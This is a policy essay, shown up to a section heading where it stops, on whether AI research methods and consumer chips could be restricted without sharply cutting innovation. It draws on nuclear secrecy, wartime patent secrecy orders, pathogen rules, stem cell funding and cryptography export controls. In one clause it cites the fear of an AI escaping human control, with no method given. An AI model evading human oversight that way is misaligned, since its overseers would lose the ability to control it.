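# Can Open Research and Consumer Hardware Be Regulated Without Sharply Reducing Innovation?

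## What would be regulated, and how lost innovation can be measured

Developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from computer chips and methods for using them. Shops sell some of these chips to the public, mostly for gaming, and researchers openly publish many of the methods. Governments that want to slow or steer AI have so far mainly targeted the large, expensive chips in data centres, and have mostly left home computers and published research alone. Past restrictions provide some evidence about whether governments could restrict those too without losing a great deal of useful invention. States have tried to hold back nuclear physics, encryption and research on dangerous microbes, and scholars have measured some of the resulting losses.

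The question becomes pressing if people can ever train powerful AI on widely available hardware using published methods, because regulation would then have to cover ordinary researchers and computer owners. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that controls would become onerous and fail sooner if training were this accessible. They conclude that governments must outlaw research into more efficient AI algorithms.

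Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and its core techniques are well known, so any attempt to stop its spread would become steadily less effective. They argue that a government that kept trying might soon be deciding which AI research and products people may share.

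Despite their different conclusions, both camps think that cheap hardware and public methods together would make light rules ineffective. They disagree about how much is at stake, which no historical case can settle. They also disagree about whether a ban on research would work and what would be lost because of it, and history offers some evidence on these questions.

### Chips, methods and weights

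A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed it to draw pictures on a screen, but the same arithmetic suits neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A consumer GPU is used in a gaming computer. A data-centre GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, has more memory and faster links to other chips, and in 2023 Asterisk magazine put the price of such chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each. Fast links matter because a large model does not fit on one chip, so thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle.

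Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. A 2023 US executive order told developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. No publicly known model had reached that level when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the order. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One inference takes far less computing than a training run, but so many people use AI that inference makes up most of the total.

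Chips are by far the easiest of these things for a government to control. An inspector can find a large data centre, a seller can refuse a customer, and either can count the chips. Few firms make or own them. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of that capacity and all Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Google alone has about as much computing power as 5 million H100 chips.

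A method offers regulators none of these points of control. Anyone who has read about it can remember it, explain it or work it out again, and inventing it may not require unusual hardware. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots, was developed with amounts of data and computing similar to what researchers already had. A rule about large computers would not have applied to its development. Yudkowsky and Soares use the transformer as their example of how one paper can change what everyone's chips can do.

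Weights are harder to classify. Training a leading model takes a data centre, but the resulting weights are a file, and a developer who publishes that file (as "open weights") cannot recall it. Epoch AI estimates that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 can run models about as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. Home hardware is still far from able to train such a model.

Chips, methods and weights are all dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Kapoor and Narayanan make this a central objection to strict control, arguing that such control burdens the people who build and lawfully use a tool, and only indirectly those who would do harm with it.

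### Where a rule can act

A government has at least seven places to intervene, and they differ enormously in how many people must obey.

| Point of control | Example of a rule | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Chip factories must register and admit inspectors | Fewer than two dozen plants, as of 2023 |
| Sale | Exporters need a licence for data-centre chips | Chip companies and their dealers |
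| Possession | Owners must enter their chips in a registry | A few cloud companies, or most households if ordinary computers count |
| Use | Developers must report training runs above a set amount of compute | A handful of firms at a high threshold, students and hobbyists at a low one |
| Funding | Public grants may not pay for a line of research | Whoever takes the grants |
| Publication | Inventors must keep an invention secret, or nobody may publish new AI algorithms | One applicant per secrecy order, or everyone who writes |
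| Hosting | Data centres must pass inspections, or websites must remove model weights | Companies that run servers |

Rules on production and sale bind a few large companies even when their product ends up in millions of homes. The essayist Scott Alexander relies on this point in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), which defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the United States and China would register chip factories, data centres and buyers of AI chips. Alexander compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which subject factories and pharmacies to inspection but barely affect anyone else. He guesses that the plan would make AI chips a few percent more expensive, while the price per FLOP falls by 30 percent a year anyway.

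He also separates this direct cost from an indirect one, the extra police powers that enforcement can bring. His example is cocaine, whose prohibition led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. He could have taken the contrast with Xanax further. A Xanax factory can lose its licence, but someone who shares an algorithm privately has none to lose, so a ban on methods looks more like the cocaine case than chip registration does.

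Rules on possession and use can be narrow or universal depending on what they target. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes a rule aimed at the frontier, meaning the largest systems at any given time, from a rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier systems stay expensive to build, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year as methods improve, so a rule against it has to cover ever smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks indefinite control of this kind would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Her argument covers misuse by terrorists and criminals, and she explicitly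 leaves out the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI that escapes human control.

By Alexander's figures, home computers are still far from mattering for training. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used data-centre chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. But these figures are for frontier models, so they are little help in predicting when a home computer will be able to train something as capable as today's best. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that small models and decentralised training are already undermining what it calls the "Big Compute" assumption, that dangerous AI will always need large clusters that governments can track.

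Rules on funding are the mildest in the table, since a scientist can look for money elsewhere. Rules on publication can reach furthest. They can include prior restraint, the legal term for an order that stops something from being published in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

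### What would count as a sharp loss

Testing whether a restriction "sharply reduces innovation" requires specifying the size and duration of the reduction. One reasonable definition is that, for at least five years, useful output in the field stays at least a third below what it would otherwise have been, and the missing work isn't done in another field or country instead. The exact numbers are a choice, but two well-studied cases help put them in context.

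In August 2001 the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimate in *Growing Stem Cells* that American output in the field was then 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and later recovered. The loss was large enough to meet the threshold set above, but it did not last.

The other case is French labour law, which imposes much heavier requirements on companies once they have 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that fewer firms just below 50 employees innovate, and that those firms respond less to new demand for their products. They put the loss at 5.7 percent of all innovation. This is a smaller percentage than the 35 percent in the stem cell case, but it applies to a whole economy rather than one area of biology.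 A rule on general-purpose computers would resemble the French case, and a lasting loss of 5 percent from such a rule would already count as sharp.

Some rules may hardly reduce innovation at all. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments can reduce risk from AI without meaningfully slowing innovation, provided they avoid heavy rules now and build the ability to regulate well later.

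### Counting what did not happen

Researchers can't observe innovation directly, so they measure it indirectly. The simplest measures are counts of papers and patents. Follow-on citations, meaning later papers or patents that cite an earlier one, show whether other people built on a result. Cost per result is the money spent divided by the number of papers produced. Researchers can also count new firms to see whether a rule keeps newcomers out, and use market share to see whether customers have moved to a rival. For example, Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China after official Nvidia exports paused. This is evidence that purchases shifted, but it doesn't show how much anyone invented.

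These measures can give opposite results for the same rule. After the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens in 2002, the number of papers published each year on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly, because research funding had surged after the attacks of September 2001. But *Pathogen Security* reports a study by Dias and colleagues in which anthrax papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3, and Ebola papers from 14 to 6.

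Neither measure shows what would have happened without the rule. The usual way to estimate this is to use a control group, a similar field that the rule did not cover. In the study by Dias and colleagues, the control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, and papers on it also fell, from 26 to 17 per million dollars. Had anthrax research followed the same trend, it would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars, but it produced 3. Ebola research would have produced about 9, but it produced 6. The rules may not have caused all of either shortfall, because the study did not account for the kind of research funded.

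Furman and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully. They took the central stem cell papers from before the 2001 decision and traced every later paper that cited them. As a control group, they mainly used early papers on RNA interference, a life sciences discovery from the same period that the funding rule did not affect. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how citations to the two groups changed after 2001, in the United States and elsewhere. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both fields alike, such as the spread of science to more countries. The method works only if the rule came as a surprise and the two fields would otherwise have developed in parallel, and the second condition is always partly a matter of judgement.

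Sometimes the restricted work was unusual from the start. During the Second World War the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, and Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, shows that it picked important ones, which eventually drew over one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent of the same class and year. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would therefore make secrecy look good for innovation. Gross instead compared inventions kept secret for different lengths of time. Nearly all the orders ended in late 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 stayed secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only months. Among firms without government research contracts, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive later citations than those from 1940, measured against ordinary patents of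 the same age and class. The gap came from citations by inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, which suggests that a generation of follow-on work was missing but the ideas were not lost for good. The orders do seem to have kept the inventions secret, since technical words from the secret patents became common in other patents and in books only from 1945.

### Less, different or elsewhere

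A fall in measured innovation in one field can mean that people invented less, that they invented something else, or that the work went abroad. Gross found that firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting out of the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time, and patents alone cannot show whether they invented less or kept their inventions secret. Gross leans towards less invention, because the effect was strongest in small firms and he would expect a switch to trade secrets to show up most in large ones. In the French case, an earlier version of the study, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), found that the labour rules suppressed small improvements but left radical inventions unharmed.

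Lost innovation is hardest to measure when work moves abroad. Part of the American recovery in stem cell research came from scientists who worked with partners in other countries, and the rest came largely from elite universities, which found other funding. The world loses little knowledge when a discovery is made in another country, but the government that imposed the rule loses position, and if it meant to prevent the research, the rule has also failed.

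Lost AI innovation is also hard to measure because regulation may be intended to reduce some research. If a state bans work on more efficient training methods because it thinks they are dangerous, it wants fewer papers on those methods. The unintended loss is whatever medicine, software or science the methods would have led to. Counting papers or patents cannot separate this loss from the intended reduction, because the same dual-use paper often contributes to both.

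## Nuclear physics: secrecy before and after the bomb

Leo Szilard tried to make nuclear physics secret before any government did. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from the Nazis, began in 1933 to look for a chain reaction, in which every atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms, and he feared from the start that it would lead to bombs. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that researchers in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the secrecy alien to science and the reaction unworkable, and they were right that the reactions he then had in mind would not work.

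In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that neutrons, particles from the atom's core, can split uranium. If the split released new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible after all. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about this work, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was working on the same question. In his memoir, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found that the split released neutrons. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. No cable had arrived weeks later, in March, when the French published their finding that it did.

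The Columbia group had found the same thing, but Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back their papers. At the end of March, his circle sent the Paris group a better plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, but journals would delay printing them and friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts. British physicists promised support, and a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed, so only the French had yet to join.

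Joliot-Curie cabled back in early April that he would publish. By Weart's account, he disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. He had also read a press report that an American laboratory had already announced the neutrons. The report was mistaken, because that laboratory had seen a different and harmless effect.

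On 22 April the French published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and some in the Soviet Union may have done so for the same reason. One laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the secrecy scheme, although Columbia's matching result suggests the secret would have been hard to keep for long.

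### The silence of 1940

Szilard had more success a year later. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of atoms. American scientists mostly kept publishing, and the US government's uranium committee left any censorship to the physicists. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded several colleagues to do the same. He told the committee that physicists who had not yet made a name sacrificed something by staying silent, and he suggested a special fund to compensate them.

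In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a step towards discovering the element later named plutonium, without noticing its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send every paper on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee would release the harmless papers and pass the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war and without any government involvement.

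Fear explains much of the change, since German troops were overrunning France that month. But Breit also had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office, whereas AI researchers can post papers online themselves.

### What the silence did abroad

The withheld results included a measurement that might have mattered to Germany. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, and a senior colleague had to persuade him to agree. The following January Walther Bothe in Heidelberg mistakenly measured a much higher absorption. The Germans gave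 up on graphite, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes the German decision to Bothe's error.

Other writers doubt that Bothe made the mistake. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who held that the measurements were correct and the graphite impure. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime results in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) and found Bothe's figure about a fifth too high, because of an error Fermi also made. The graphite was still unsuitable, and German industry had no purer raw material to make it from. American graphite was little better until physicists found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania. By February 1942 German army reviewers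 knew about the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's number would have been of little use to the Germans, because Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had already predicted the same value in 1939. Their account deserves more weight than the story of Bothe's mistake because it is based on the wartime reports, while that story relies a good deal on what Heisenberg said after the war. We cannot tell from it what the army would have done if it had known that Fermi thought graphite would work. But the historian Mark Walker argues that German officials and scientists did not expect any bomb to be ready in time for the war (his view is summarised in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*), and one published number would hardly have changed that.

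In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had co-discovered a form of fission in 1940, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and that nobody was citing his discovery. He concluded that the Americans had a secret programme, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the same clue was available in Germany. German scientists seem to have missed it. They believed they were ahead of everyone else and did not check.

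Flerov's letter may not have changed much. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence already had better information. A spy in London had reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and Moscow also obtained a British government report that found a bomb feasible. The self-censorship kept results from people who relied on journals, but a state with spies could learn more than the journals would have printed.

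### Secrecy orders and their cost

In July 1940 Congress authorised the US patent office to order that inventions be kept secret, and the programme that followed provides the best measurement of the harm secrecy does. An applicant who received an order could not disclose the invention or appeal the order. From 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. By Gross's count, wartime orders covered roughly one in 25 applications. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

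Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because they stayed secret after 1945, so his results describe fields such as radar and synthetic rubber. The citation gap of nearly 15 percent described earlier reflects whether other inventors built on an invention at all. He could detect no loss for patents that went on to collect many citations. He found a loss among companies without government research contracts, but not among companies with them, which could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

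To see whether secrecy also kept products off the market, Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and looked for them in the sales catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. This suggests that secrecy delayed products by a few years, though the evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

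These losses are well short of the standard for a sharp loss set out earlier, a third of a field's output for five years. But the programme ended after five years, and at the height of the war more than half of all applications in the ten most affected classes of invention became secret. A permanent programme on that scale could have done much more damage. Congress made the power to order secrecy permanent in 1951, though each order expires after a year unless an agency renews it. In the 1970s officials used this power against cryptographers.

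### Information that is born secret

Atomic energy came under a stricter rule than other official secrets, most of which begin when an official classifies a document. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a whole subject as "restricted data": everything about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified page.

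Because the definition includes energy, the rule also reached civilian research. Both superpowers kept their fusion power research highly secret until a 1955 international conference in Geneva, after which their scientists began to cooperate, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Until then, each side had to rediscover what the other had already learned.

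The government tested the rule against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only unclassified sources. The government said that even public facts could become secret when a writer put them together. On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which was, to his knowledge, the first prior restraint of its kind in American history.

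Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He based his decision on what he called a disparity of risk. A later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

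The injunction lasted about six months. It bound one magazine, and everyone else could still get the material Morland had used. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter too, and several more threatened to. The government dropped the case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the article appeared in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts.

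The government had also weakened its own case. According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, it admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of comparable documents and put them on public library shelves. The lawsuit had given people a reason to look, because readers who might never have noticed Morland's article now knew that it contained something important and that the pieces were publicly available.

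The government withdrew, so no higher court decided whether it may suppress what private citizens work out for themselves. Wellerstein considers the legal basis for doing so "very vulnerable". In The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*, he argues that agencies have settled challenges to patent secrecy orders, or released the information, to avoid a ruling on the question.

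### Why the bomb spread slowly

Officials had evidence long before the *Progressive* case that secrecy could not keep a determined country from designing a weapon. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few physicists without access to secrets could produce a credible design for an atomic bomb. The participants, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and later Robert Selden, had all recently finished their doctorates. They succeeded after about three years, according to the National Security Archive (2025). Under the born-secret rule, their work was classified as soon as they produced it.

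President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, there are nine. If knowledge had been the main obstacle, many more countries would probably have built bombs. The National Security Archive identifies access to fissile material, the special uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, as the most significant barrier. Natural uranium is common, but turning it into fissile material takes large plants, years of work and a lot of money.

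The Soviet programme shows how much nuclear material matters even to a state that has stolen the design. By June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme. The Americans had taken about as long without a design to copy. Soviet scientists were short of uranium throughout the war and afterwards got it from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and new mines in Central Asia that used prison labour. Material doesn't account for the whole four years, because wartime destruction also slowed them and they checked everything Fuchs had told them. They had no useful intelligence on the hydrogen bomb and worked out a design themselves. The New York Review of Books dates their first hydrogen bomb test to 1953, and by Warren's reckoning the Americans had exploded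 theirs only about a year earlier.

The bomb also spread slowly for reasons other than material. Germany and Japan have long had the industry to build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. Some of the necessary knowledge is also hard to write down. James Frank, the Livermore physicist who introduced the experiment to officials, told them that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to transfer. But a country that has to build large plants first has time to acquire these skills.

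By the end of the war, Szilard had come to favor controlling material. According to CERN Courier, he and the physicist James Franck were telling policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that fissile material needed international control. Governments later built a system to inspect that material, and some advocates of an AI treaty now take it as a model.

Because of that barrier, secrecy about bomb design could fail without disaster. Newspapers printed the hydrogen bomb secret in 1979, but no country could turn it into a weapon without an industry that inspectors and spies had a fair chance of noticing. Governments could therefore leave most of nuclear physics open and concentrate on controlling a few kinds of plant. That control worked without secrecy, but secrecy still had some value as a supplement. It could delay a rival, and Warren was right that a delay can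 matter a great deal.

Data-centre chips could be a similar chokepoint for AI as long as dangerous models need very many of them. But a leak about bomb design left the nuclear chokepoint intact, while published training methods can gradually remove the one for AI, as in Toner's imagined world where bombs need less and less uranium. Governments therefore have more reason to want control over AI methods than they had over bomb designs, though the record of 1939 and 1979 suggests this control would be at least as hard to keep.

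## Cryptography: from the 1970s dispute to the NSA request of 2026

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, has no equivalent of fissile material for a government to control. A cipher is a mathematical procedure that any computer can run, so a government that wants to restrict it has to restrict software, papers or people. For decades the US government hardly needed to, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American official messages and reads foreign ones, dominated the subject and few outsiders studied it.

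In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, two people first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how strangers could agree on a key over a line that others were tapping, which is roughly how a browser now protects a credit card number. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system built on the idea. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already found equivalent methods between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but this gave it a lead of only a few years.

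### A letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that authors who sent work on cryptography abroad, or presented it to foreigners at a conference, might be breaking the law. American export rules put cipher equipment and technical data about it on the same list as weapons, and exporters of anything on the list needed a licence from the State Department. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but journalists soon found out. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this.

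The IEEE told its authors that they and their employers were responsible for obeying the law. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Hellman but worried about his students, so at a conference that October he read their papers while they stood beside him. At MIT, Rivest and his colleagues had offered their report on RSA to readers of *Scientific American*, and thousands had asked for it. The group held back the copies for several months while lawyers studied the rules, then mailed them, and the government prosecuted nobody.

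The NSA made a more direct attempt in spring 1978. At its request, the patent office issued secrecy orders, under the 1951 law described earlier, for a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Most inventors who receive such orders are military contractors with little reason to object, but Davida and Nicolai went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government lifted Davida's order within a couple of months and Nicolai's by the autumn.

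That May, Justice Department lawyers had also told the White House that using the export rules to stop private cryptographers from publishing would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The State Department left the rules unchanged, and the public did not learn of the opinion until 1980, so researchers spent two years worrying that the government could legally block their publications.

### Admiral Inman's voluntary review

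Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in the same month as Meyer's letter, was the first director to argue his case in public. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestrained publication could lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the NSA could not read, and could expose weaknesses in American ones. He had suggested giving the NSA a legal power over cryptography like the government's power over atomic energy. Congress never granted it, so Inman relied on requests.

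The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics and an NSA lawyer to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group proposed that authors send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication. The agency would read each paper quickly and, if it had concerns, ask for changes or a delay and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to a small committee with members from both sides. Authors could also ignore the committee or not submit their papers. Davida, a member of the group, still dissented. He argued that businesses and private citizens needed good ciphers as much as spies did and would get them only from open research.

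Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, but many did not. The agency seldom asked for changes, so those who took part lost little. The scheme resembled the committee that Gregory Breit set up for fission papers in 1940, but Breit had the support of editors, and the war in Europe helped him persuade his colleagues. The NSA had neither advantage. Cryptographers were meanwhile founding their own annual conference and an international association, whose members in other countries had no reason to consult an American intelligence agency.

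An incident in 1989 showed that voluntary review could do little once somebody objected. Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman, had designed new ciphers at Xerox. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to reviewers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

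### How export law came to exclude published research

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was buying, copying and stealing Western technology for its military, and some American officials wanted to keep Soviet scientists away from university research. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) the panel concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a great deal from Western technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. The panel thought the United States would stay ahead by working faster, which required open discussion.

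Corson's panel would still accept restrictions on university research, but only if four conditions were all met. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to use, and it had to have direct military applications. Losing the information had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, or the other countries with the information had to guard it equally well.

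*The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information*, by two Justice Department lawyers (Cinquegrana and Shepherd, 1984), sets out how far the law reached at the time. An American who described a controlled process to a foreign visitor, or let the visitor look at the equipment, had exported the information, even within the United States. Taken literally, this covered almost any technical conversation with a foreigner. The Commerce Department eased this restriction by granting everyone a standing licence for publicly available information and for scientific information not directly tied to industrial production.

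Cinquegrana and Shepherd saw a weakness in this arrangement. Officials wanted to control information because of what a rival could do with it, but the rules sorted it by how close it was to production. That usually works in a field like metallurgy, where turning a paper into a product takes a long time. But a programmer can turn a published cipher into working software in a few days, so even pure research in cryptography can quickly become useful to a rival, as can research on AI methods.

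President Reagan turned the panel's general conclusion into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and said those results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If federally funded research needed protection, the agency funding it should classify it, preferably before the work began. This ruled out treating research as officially open while expecting scientists to be careful whom they told about it.

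By 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls on dual-use goods, answered scientists' questions in its regulations. A researcher could send a foreign journal a paper on a controlled technology without a licence, because publication would make the contents public anyway. A professor could teach chip design to foreign students, and could write to an Iranian colleague about unpublished results if the work was fundamental research. A company scientist whose employer might keep the results as trade secrets probably did need a licence to discuss them with a colleague from Vietnam. The government could apply these rules without judging the danger of each paper, though they often made it easier to tell the whole world something than to tell one foreigner.

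The same exclusions hold today, according to *Publicly Available Information*, Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, but special requirements still apply to some encryption software. That exception is left over from the longest fight over American export law, which was more about software than research papers.

### Forty bits

By the 1990s ordinary software companies wanted to build encryption into their products. The government let Americans use strong ciphers at home, but in products sold abroad it limited the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export certain ciphers with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and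 a 40-bit version elsewhere. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez recovered the 40-bit key to a test message in eight days, using spare time on computers at his workplace.

The rule did little to stop people who gave software away. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export limit, and it quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into software.

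In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried another route and proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two government agencies each held half of a spare key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. The government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard, but few other buyers wanted a phone that the government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption while defeating the part that gave police access. The project had effectively ended within a few years.

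Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the main court challenge. He had written a cipher called Snuffle and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it. Officials told him that he needed a licence, as if he were an arms exporter. He sued in 1995. The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is a form of speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and an appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. That ruling never became settled law, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government changed its rules before they could decide. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work. The government had also retreated in the *Progressive* case before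 a higher court could rule on the limits of its authority.

The rules changed in two main steps. In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's weapons list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and let programmers post source code if they told the government where to find it. Bernstein's lawsuit and hard lobbying by American software companies were among the reasons. The controls were also becoming less effective. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

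### What the weak ciphers cost

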